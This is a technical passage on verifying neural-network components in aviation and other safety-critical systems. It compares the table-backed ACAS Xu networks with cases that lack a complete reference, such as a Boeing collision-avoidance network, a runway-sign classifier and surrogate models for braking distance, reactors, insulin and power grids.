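Julian and colleagues suggest that networks could one day represent much larger and more complex policies. Each new variable multiplies the size of a table. If designers added the intruder's turn rate with ten possible values, the standard tables would grow from 449 million states to 4.5 billion. One of the public networks would need one more input, which would add 50 weights to its first layer, although it would probably also need more units to stay accurate.

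A larger table exists, because engineers thinned the optimiser's output by a factor of 180 to get the prototype table. The full output must have had about 22 billion states, and their advisories would take up 8 GB at three bits each. At the speed that Jia and Rinard measured for a small network, one processor core could check all of those states in under three hours. A developer could therefore verify a network against a table that is far too large to carry on an aircraft. But a diagram might compress this table too, because the engineers removed states where the scores changed smoothly, and many of those probably have the same advisory as their neighbours.

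Aircraft are also getting more memory. Irfan and colleagues report that ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, has already flown with its table. The prototype table they studied takes up about 2 GB. The networks they trained on it take up only 792 kB but give the wrong advisory in 5.6% of states, which is almost 7 million states.

A verified network is therefore most useful when the table is small enough to compute and check on the ground but too large to carry on the aircraft, even in compressed form. On older avionics, this is true of the ACAS Xu table of scores but not of a table of its advisories.

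## Which features of the case made verification possible?

Checking the ACAS Xu networks against their table depended on seven features, and two other learned components show what happens without them. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes one, a Boeing network that learned to avoid other aircraft without a table. The other is the runway-sign classifier from the first section, a hypothetical system that finds signs in camera images.

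| Feature | ACAS Xu | Boeing network | Runway-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference output for every input | the table | none | none |
| Reference that an authority accepts | the published standard | none | none |
| Inputs | 5 physical quantities | 8 physical quantities | 49,152 colour values |
| Operating range | a range for each input | a range for each input, but some combinations are impossible | "normal lighting conditions" and "clear visibility" |
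| Output | one of 5 advisories | any turn rate from −3 to 3 degrees per second | class, position and size of each sign |
| Network | ReLU, 13,305 parameters | mostly ReLU, 4,801 parameters | YOLOv2, an object-detection network |
| Fallback | the table's own advisory | a separate backup planner | no output |

### What can engineers check without a table?

The Boeing network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training favours those that earn more reward. It received a penalty when the aircraft came within 2,000 m of each other and a reward for returning to its route. It later flew in a controlled experiment with two small aircraft.

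Cofer and two colleagues then checked the network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Nobody had a list of correct turns, so they had to write their own requirements:

- If the aircraft are exactly 2,000 m apart and a turn can stop them from getting closer, the network must make that turn. It failed at every intruder angle they sampled.
- A tiny change in the inputs must not switch a left turn to a right turn. At one of five test points, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs turned a strong left into a right.
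- In six typical encounters, the network must do what an engineer would expect, such as turn when another aircraft approaches head-on. It failed in five of them.

The first requirement comes from geometry. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, only the angles determine whether the gap between them shrinks. The ownship can turn by at most 3 degrees before the next decision, so its choice of turn matters only when the two headings differ by less than that. The requirement therefore covers a narrow set of states and does not specify how to turn in others.

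Cofer and his colleagues blame these failures on training in a simulator that rarely produced the critical states. Training on a table avoids this problem because the table includes every grid state, however rare in flight. A table also helps engineers interpret failures. When an ACAS Xu network violated property 8, the table showed that the network was wrong. But if the Boeing network turns sharply while the intruder is far away, an engineer has to judge whether the turn or the requirement is at fault.

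In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues derived a more complete requirement for a simpler problem. Two simulated aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant speed and control only their vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which tries to escape with as little change in height as possible. This network, too, was trained by reinforcement learning.

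The game is simple enough to calculate which accelerations leave the ownship able to avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does next. Genin and colleagues call a state critical if some accelerations do this and others do not. If an encounter starts early enough, a network that chooses one of these safe accelerations in every critical state avoids every collision.

The state space was divided into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. The network could be proved safe in only 21,400 of the critical cubes, and over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample, so the solver's rejections were mostly correct.

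A proof of safety does not always need a table, because the requirement can sometimes be derived from physics. But this requirement restricts the network in only 0.8% of the cubes. In the rest, it permits any acceleration, including a steep and needless climb, whereas a table specifies what to do in those states too.

### Why does an authority have to accept the reference?

A reference can give an output for every input and still be wrong. Suppose a developer trains a large network to avoid collisions and then compresses it into a small one. The developer can compare the two networks on every state of a grid, but perfect agreement would show only that the small network matches the large one on those states, including any mistakes.

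The HCAS table has the same limitation because no standards body has published it as the correct behaviour for an aircraft. A manufacturer would have to validate it first.

An authority may find formulas like those of Genin and colleagues easier to accept than a trained network, because an engineer can follow the derivation. It would still have to accept the assumptions, such as the limit on how hard the intruder can accelerate.

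### How fast does the number of cases grow?

Distance and the two angles each have about 40 values in the standard tables. If every input had 40 values, each additional input would multiply the number of grid states by 40 and the number of boxes between them by 39. The times below assume 2.2 million states per second, which Jia and Rinard measured for a small network on one processor core, and 3 milliseconds per box, which DeepPoly took in the 2021 experiment.

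| Inputs | Grid states | Time to run them all | Boxes | Time for fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.03 seconds | 59,000 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 1 second | 2.3 million | 2 hours |
| 5 | 102 million | 46 seconds | 90 million | 3 days |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 30 minutes | 3.5 billion | 4 months |
| 7 | 164 billion | 20 hours | 137 billion | 13 years |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 34 days | 5.4 trillion | 500 years |

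The standard tables stay manageable partly because they use only 12 values for each speed and 10 for τ. With 40 values for all six variables, each table would have 4.1 billion states instead of 90 million.

Eight inputs, as in the Boeing network, are near the limit for checking every state. A hundred processor cores could run the network on all 6.6 trillion states in about eight hours, but with two more inputs the job would take 1,600 times as long.

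Images have far too many possible versions to test every one. An image of 8 × 8 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, or about 18 billion billion. Running a network on all of them at the same speed would take about 260,000 years. At 28 × 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10²³⁶. The runway-sign classifier takes images of 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, and if each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has over 118,000 digits.

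These counts exaggerate the task, because nearly all of these images look like random noise that no aircraft camera would produce. A developer would need to check only realistic images, but would first have to define "realistic" precisely enough for a program to use. ACAS Xu avoids both difficulties, and CAISAR's tutorial attributes ACAS Xu's popularity as a benchmark to its "low dimensionality and well-defined semantics".

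Cofer makes the same distinction in his proposed first steps for certification. He would allow networks even at Level A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values, but he explicitly excludes images.

### Which of the other features are essential?

A listed operating range specifies which inputs to check and lets the aircraft detect when it has left the range. Pagetti (2023) defines the range for ACAS Xu simply as a set of limits on the inputs. This works well because the inputs are largely independent. An intruder at any distance can be at any angle and on any heading.

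Other systems have inputs that depend on each other. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that developers usually combine the inputs' separate ranges anyway. The verifier may then find counterexamples that could never occur and are meaningless for certification. For example, the Boeing network receives the distance to its planned route and the distance to the route's starting point. The first can never exceed the second, so if both range from 0 to 10,000 m, half of the combinations are impossible. Liu proposes using the smallest convex shape that contains the realistic inputs, which in this example is a triangle instead of a square.

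An error is easy to define when a network has only a few possible outputs. The ACAS Xu networks give either the table's advisory or a different one. Comparing the Boeing network with a table would require a tolerance, because the network can return any turn rate in its range. If the table gave 1.5 degrees per second and the network 1.4, the headings would differ by 6 degrees after a minute, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Developers also need a tolerance when they check the ACAS Xu networks' scores instead of their advisories. For the runway-sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues count a sign as found if its class is right and the predicted frame overlaps the labelled one by more than 50%.

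The size and type of the network matter less. The grid check works for any type of network, but box proofs are more restrictive. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* lists its safety question as decidable for ReLU networks but not for networks with sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. A question is decidable if some procedure always reaches a definite answer.

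Engineers can sometimes work around a function that a verifier can't handle. The last unit of the Boeing network applies tanh, an S-shaped function that Marabou could not handle. Because tanh always increases, Cofer and his colleagues could remove it and convert the output limits to match. For example, an output above 0.5 corresponds to a value above 0.549 before tanh. The missing requirements were a bigger problem. Size was not the obstacle, since the network has about a third as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

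A fallback that stores the correct advisory for each state the network gets wrong saves memory only if the network makes few mistakes. Irfan and colleagues' ACAS sXu table has 121 million states, so recording each mistake takes 27 bits for its position and 3 for the correct advisory. A plain list of advisories needs only 3 bits per state. If the network were wrong in more than 10% of states, the fallback alone would be larger than the plain list. Irfan and colleagues' networks were wrong in 5.6%.

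Without a table, the fallback has to be another controller. In the flight tests that Cofer describes, a monitor predicted where the network's plan and a backup plan would take the aircraft, then chose between them. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) warns that two such controllers can interfere with each other and keep the aircraft from reaching its goal. The risk is lower in ACAS Xu because the network and the safety net follow the same table.

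### Why is a camera different?

An engineer can require the runway-sign classifier to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. This requirement relies on the reader knowing what a sign looks like, because nobody can write down which pixel arrays show one.

Developers use examples instead. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) treat the datasets as high-level software requirements. They require images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tag each image with its conditions and count the images for each condition.

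These conditions have 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, but the tagged set appears to contain only 552 images. That would leave at least 744 combinations without an image, even if each individual condition had plenty. Even an image for every combination would not be a complete specification, because it would not cover the same scene with a shadow across the sign.

The fallback is also weaker than in ACAS Xu. The system runs two networks with different designs and training data, and gives no output when they disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues rely on this arrangement to justify 5 of the 23 certification objectives they examined, including those on traceability and test coverage. But both networks can make the same mistake, and withholding the output is a poor substitute for giving the right one when an aircraft is taxiing by itself. To keep the system available over 95% of the time,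 they also had to count the networks as agreeing when their two predicted frames share as little as 32% of the area they cover together.

A statistical target can replace a complete specification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a camera-based runway detector that may fail in at most one approach in 10,000. People label the runway edges in its training images. As with ACAS Xu, the developers encourage overfitting, and the training images cover every runway where the detector will be used. But changes in the light, the weather or the aircraft's position can still produce images that were not in the training set. With testing alone, the developers would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the target.

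Pagetti's certification group moved from ACAS Xu to a network that recognises French railway signals. There was no table to compare this network with, so the group worked instead on requirements for the dataset and on statistical guarantees.

Faster solvers have made larger networks practical to verify, but they do not remove this difficulty, because someone must still specify a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Even if a solver could check every possible 128 × 128 image in a second, someone would have to specify which images show a sign.

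A program that could make that decision reliably could serve as the reference, but it might also make the network unnecessary, as the table nearly does in ACAS Xu. Cofer makes a similar point about aviation in general. For the simplest functions, alternatives to a network already exist, and the network just saves memory or computing time. Networks are most useful for perception, where they are also hardest to verify.

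A known relationship between the scene and the sensor data can help verification. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry study a robot whose network processes images from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The obstacles have known, flat-sided shapes, so the robot's position determines what an ideal sensor would measure. An engineer can then state the safety requirement in terms of positions and work out which starting positions are safe. Images from an airport camera have no such simple relationship to the scene. A simulator could provide one, but the proof would apply only to simulated images.

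### Are partial specifications enough?

Most learned components have no complete reference, so developers could instead verify just the requirements they can write down. There is a good case for this, because requirements for ordinary software also leave some choices open, and a table may specify far more than safety requires. But a useless system can satisfy each of the usual kinds of partial specification.

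| Partial specification | Example | A useless system that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | more wear never increases a part's estimated remaining life | one that gives every part the same estimate |
| Local robustness | a small change in the inputs does not change the advisory | one that always advises COC |
| Safe envelope | every action leaves a way to avoid a collision | a car that always brakes as hard as it can |

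Checking monotonicity can expose faults in a network. Cofer reports that Collins Aerospace and EASA checked it, along with stability and robustness, in a network that estimates how much longer equipment will last. But a monotonicity check only compares the network's estimates with each other, so it would miss an error that shifted all of them by the same amount.

Local robustness is a poor predictor of safety, whether it is high or low. Irfan and colleagues found that their ACAS sXu networks gave the right advisory throughout 97.68% of the tested volume on average, and the figure for one network was only 67%. They nevertheless proved that the networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 ft apart when both speeds are fixed and the intruder flies straight. The same method could guarantee only 781 ft for the table. Their robustness test is stricter than an ordinary one because it takes the correct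 advisory for each region from the table. Without a table, a test can show only that the network is consistent with itself.

Training for robustness may not help much either. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried several such methods on controllers for centimetre-sized drones that glide like seeds (*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, 2025). The methods improved performance and robustness, but the researchers call them "limited in scope and usefulness".

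Safe envelopes, which limit a controller to actions proven safe, are much more useful. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* gives the example of a car following another. The car may always brake fully, but it may hold its speed or accelerate only if a formula based on the gap and the relative speed permits it. A logical proof shows that any controller within these limits avoids a collision, however long the trip, so a verifier has to show only that the network stays within them. In vertical collision avoidance, the same approach proves some scenarios safe and lists all the unsafe regions in others. Developers can use that list to retrain the network or build a fallback.

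Keeping the network within a safety envelope can be better for safety than making it agree with an imperfect table, but an envelope does not prevent needless alerts. In requirements-based verification, the developer can trace the safety requirement to the network's behaviour but cannot trace some of that behaviour back to any requirement.

A second rule could forbid alerts when the aircraft would pass far apart anyway. The two rules would exclude a system that never turns and one that always does. They would still not specify what to do in many encounters where a turn is safe but not clearly necessary. The ACAS Xu table specifies an advisory for those cases, and a few short rules cannot reproduce those advisories.

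*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calls for a more principled way to choose the properties a network must satisfy. It treats the encounter as a Markov decision process and derives probabilistic guarantees from the advisories the network might give. These guarantees can put an upper limit on the overall risk without a table, but they do not determine the right advisory in each state.

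Partial specifications are enough to verify some important safety requirements, but not to rule out unintended behaviour in general. Envelopes depend on physical quantities such as distance and speed. If a network receives only pixels, another component must measure those quantities before anyone can check whether the network's actions stay within the envelope.

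## Which other learned components have a comparable reference?

Any network that copies an existing calculation has a reference, because developers can run the original and compare the answers. Engineers call such a copy a surrogate model, and they usually build one because the original is too slow or too large for the machine that has to run it.

| Component | Reference | What developers showed | Furthest stage |
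|---|---|---|---|
| Estimators for aircraft, such as braking distance | physics model | never underestimates, or rarely does | tests on industrial data |
| Reactor controllers | program that plans ahead | limit on the error, or a probability of staying within it | simulation |
| Insulin controllers | program that plans ahead | close agreement on past data | trials with 6 and 15 adults |
| Power-grid schedulers | program that finds the cheapest schedule | worst-case error | benchmark grids |

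Each of these references is a program, not a finite table, so developers can run it on any input they choose but not on every input. The closest match to ACAS Xu is ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, whose prototype table Irfan and colleagues compressed into networks. Engine controllers also read settings from calibration tables, but these usually have only two or three inputs and fit in memory, so there is little reason to replace them with a network.

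### Why is a program harder to check than a table?

Suppose a program calculates how far an aircraft rolls after landing. The aircraft slows by 2 m/s every second, so from a speed of v m/s it stops in v²/4 metres. A network copies the program for speeds from 40 to 80 m/s, and its answer is within 2 m of the program's at each of the 41 whole-number speeds.

The network could still be badly wrong at 60.5 m/s. Adding three ReLU units is enough to lower its answer there by 300 m without changing its answers below 60.4 or above 60.6 m/s, so the test at whole-number speeds would miss the error.

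To rule this out, developers need a limit on how fast each function can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is L, moving the input by r changes the output by at most L·r. The slope of v²/4 is v/2, so the program's constant is 40 (metres per m/s). Suppose the network's constant is 45. Call the program f and the network N, and let r be the distance from v to the nearest tested speed s. Then

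|f(v) − N(v)| ≤ |f(v) − f(s)| + |f(s) − N(s)| + |N(s) − N(v)| ≤ 40r + 2 + 45r

Halfway between two whole-number speeds, r is 0.5 and the error is at most 44.5 m. More samples give a tighter limit, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

| Gap between samples | Samples | Largest possible error | Samples with six inputs divided as finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 41 | 44.5 m | 4.8 billion |
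| 0.2 m/s | 201 | 10.5 m | 66 trillion |
| 0.1 m/s | 401 | 6.25 m | 4,200 trillion |

With samples every 0.2 m/s, the developer could add 10.5 m to every estimate. The estimate would then never be too short and would be at most 21 m too long.

ACAS Xu needs no Lipschitz constant if the network rounds its inputs, because the table-based system rounds them too. Rounding helps less with the braking program. Rounding the speed to the nearest whole number would leave only 41 different inputs, but the correct distances for the real and rounded speeds can differ by almost 20 m, so the error could still reach about 22 m.

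Engineers can calculate a Lipschitz constant for the network from its weights. To calculate one for the program, they need its equations, because test runs cannot rule out a steep change in output between the tested inputs. If the output jumps, as the ACAS Xu advisory does at a boundary, no Lipschitz constant exists.

### Guarantees for every input

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses the same inequality for networks that copy model-predictive controllers. Such a controller uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new state. This repeated planning takes a lot of computation.

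They tested their method on a simulated chemical reactor. The network receives four concentrations and sets the concentration of one feed between 1.0 and 1.5 mol/L, with an allowed error of 0.05. The Lipschitz constants were 3.15 for the controller and 3.5 for the network, and the network could be off by up to 0.01 at the samples. Every state therefore had to lie within (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006 of a sample, which required 6.4 million samples. In 16,000 simulated decisions, the largest error was 0.00086, far below the 0.05 limit, and the network was 35 times faster than the original controller.

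The guarantee also covers the reactor's behaviour over time. Alsmeier and colleagues design the original controller to keep the reactor within its limits despite any error of up to 0.05. The proof that it does so also applies to a network that stays within that error. The ACAS Xu table has no proof of safety that could apply to a network in this way.

However, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the controller's constant by measuring its slope at 10,000 points, so the controller could be steeper elsewhere. Their theorem also requires a nearby sample from the same smooth region of the controller's behaviour, and dense sampling alone doesn't ensure this. The error limit is proved only if the estimated constant is high enough and such a sample exists.

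*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) avoids Lipschitz constants by using functions that never decrease when an input increases. Braking distance, for example, never decreases as speed rises. In the invented example, the correct distance is 900 m at 60 m/s and 1,225 m at 70 m/s, so it is at most 1,225 m anywhere between. If the network's output is at least 1,225 m at 60 m/s and never decreases as speed rises, it can't underestimate in that range. The network is sure to have this property if it has no negative weights and uses only units whose output never falls as their input rises.

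The method gives up accuracy, since its answer at 60 m/s is at least 325 m too long. Samples every 1 m/s would reduce the error to about 30 m, but a fine grid soon becomes too large as inputs are added. Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs and a grid of 150,000 points, which allows only about seven values per input. In flight, the aircraft compares the result with a threshold before it takes a certain action. An overestimate makes it act less often, but it still acts only when doing so is safe.

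| Network | Typical error | Share of tests without an underestimate | Guaranteed never to underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary training with 300 added to the targets | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Never-decreasing network | 309.3 | 100% | yes |

Most of the error in the last row comes from the coarse grid. The correct value rises by an average of 262.7 from the lowest corner of a grid cell to the highest, and the network has to allow for that rise. Gauffriau and colleagues nevertheless call the results acceptable for the application. The network has about 17,000 parameters, roughly a tenth of the number of points in the dataset.

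### Putting the reference into the proof

Sampling is unnecessary if a verifier can work with the reference's equations. Venzke, Qu and colleagues did this in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) for networks that set each power station's output. The reference is a program that finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading generators or lines. In the simplified, linear version of this problem, a known set of conditions holds exactly when a schedule is the cheapest. Venzke and colleagues gave a solver these conditions and the ReLU network's equations, and it searched for the demand at which the network's schedule differs most from the cheapest one.

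They let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and compared the result with the largest difference in 100,000 examples. Each difference below is for the worst generator, expressed as a share of that generator's range and averaged over five networks.

| Grid | Inputs | Largest difference in the examples | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 3 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
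| 30 nodes | 21 | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 39 nodes | 21 | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| 57 nodes | 42 | 0.5% | 18.6% |
| 118 nodes | 99 | 35.0% | 265.7% |

A difference above 100% means the network assigns a generator an output outside its physical range. On the largest of these grids, the worst power line overload was 511 MW, compared with 16 MW in the examples. The worst error found in even 100,000 examples can therefore be far smaller than a network's worst possible error.

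This method handles 99 inputs, too many to cover with a grid of samples. The solver couldn't finish the comparison within three hours for power grids of 162 and 300 nodes. The results also cover only the linear version of the problem, not the full physics of alternating current.

One shortcut also weakens the claim that these worst cases are exact. To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated units that were always active in the examples as permanently active, and those that were always inactive as permanently inactive. They fixed more than half of the units this way. A pattern of demand not in the examples could switch one of them, so the calculated worst case may not be the real one.

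The largest errors occurred at the edges of the input range, so it helps to train the network on a wider range than it will face in use. On three of the grids, limiting demand to 68–92% after training on 60–100% cut every worst case by more than 80%. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, also reduced the worst violations by using the physical equations during training.

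### Guarantees that hold with high probability

If developers can't bound how fast the reference changes or write down its equations, they can still run it on random inputs and estimate how often the network is wrong. Airbus researchers used this approach for a network that estimates braking distance. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) explains that the authorities have accepted the physics model the network copies, but that this model is too computationally demanding for the aircraft's computers. Overestimating the distance may cause a needless warning, while underestimating it could let an aircraft run off the runway.

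After ordinary training, the network underestimated about 55% of the time. The simplest remedy is to find its largest underestimate on a set of calibration samples and add that amount to every output. But choosing the correction and measuring the remaining error rate on the same samples could make the network look safer than it is. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore proved a limit on the error rate in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020) that holds for all possible corrections at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

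With 181,000 calibration samples, the corrected network was guaranteed to underestimate at most 4 times in 10,000. There is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing calibration samples so unrepresentative that this limit is false. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94, even with a training method that takes the later correction into account. Other training methods gave errors of 112 and 142.

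This guarantee is an average over the sampled conditions, so the errors could all fall in a few of them. If short, wet runways made up 1 in 2,500 of the samples, the network could underestimate on every one of them and still meet the limit. Pagetti lists a guarantee for each input as the ideal, but notes that it would require knowing how the inputs are distributed.

Aviation can also require much smaller probabilities, such as a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours (Claviere, 2020, *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*). The figures are not directly comparable, because one is per estimate and the other is per flight hour, and not every underestimate causes an accident. But to show with the same confidence that underestimates occur less than once in a billion estimates, developers would need about 21 billion error-free samples.

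Ducoffe also describes a formal check that needs no such sampling. The check relies on braking distance rising with speed and computes linear bounds on the network between grid points, so the network can have negative weights. No such network appears to be in service, but the runway-overrun alerts that Dubois expected EASA to approve first depend on braking distance.

Statistical guarantees are common for controllers too. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reviews several that use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the likely gap between a measured success rate and the true one. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues trained a network on 1.6 million decisions by a controller for a simulated reactor with two inputs. They then ran 34,980 simulations from random starting states,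 and in 99.87% of them the network's error stayed within the allowed limit throughout. Subtracting 0.87 percentage points for the limited sample, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, gives 99% confidence that the reactor stays within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

Insulin controllers have come closest to everyday use. UVA School of Medicine's *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (2024) reports a trial in which 15 adults used a neural version of an existing controller. Their blood sugar stayed in the target range for almost the same share of the time as with the original, and the network needed much less computation. Pryor and colleagues tried a later version on six adults, and its network used about 1/300 as much memory as the controller it copied.

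*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, on past data, 99% of that version's doses differed from the original's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. The doses did not differ when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. These measurements are encouraging, but they don't limit how large the difference could be for the other 1% of doses or in situations missing from the data. Commercial systems still rely on three main classes of control algorithm, including model-predictive control, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*.

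### How common are such components?

No survey appears to count how many learned components have a reference function. The closest is *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, mainly with transport in mind. It sorts the papers by technique, such as robustness, explainability and verification, rather than by whether a correct answer is available for every input. It also reports little variety in the datasets and models researchers use, so even a count of papers would be a poor guide to the components companies want to build.

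The examples above suggest that a reference is common when a network replaces a calculation and missing when it replaces human perception. The first group is large, with a substantial literature on controllers alone, but its networks tend to be small. Ducoffe puts surrogate models at about 50,000 parameters, compared with 700,000 to more than 86 million for networks that process images, time series or language.

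A complete, finite table that the authorities already accept is much rarer. Of the components discussed here, the braking-distance estimator comes closest, because its physics model has official approval. It lacks only a finite list of inputs that would let developers check every case.

### What if the reference is a larger network?

Developers often train a small network to imitate a larger one. The larger network gives an answer for any input, so developers can measure how often the two disagree without human labels. Its equations are also known, so if both are ReLU networks, a verifier can search for the input on which they differ most, much as Venzke and colleagues did with the power-grid program.

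For images, such a search would probably find large differences, because a small network learns to match the larger one on realistic images, not on every possible array of pixels. Developers would usually have to settle for a statistical guarantee.

This can still save work. Suppose a large runway detector passes the test of 30,000 random approaches described earlier, so it fails at most once in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If a smaller copy then agrees with it on another 30,000 random approaches, the two disagree at most once in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The smaller copy therefore fails at most twice in 10,000 approaches, with at least 90% confidence. People need to check the answers only for the first set of approaches.

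Agreement still can't reveal mistakes that the two networks share, so developers have to test the larger one against the real world.
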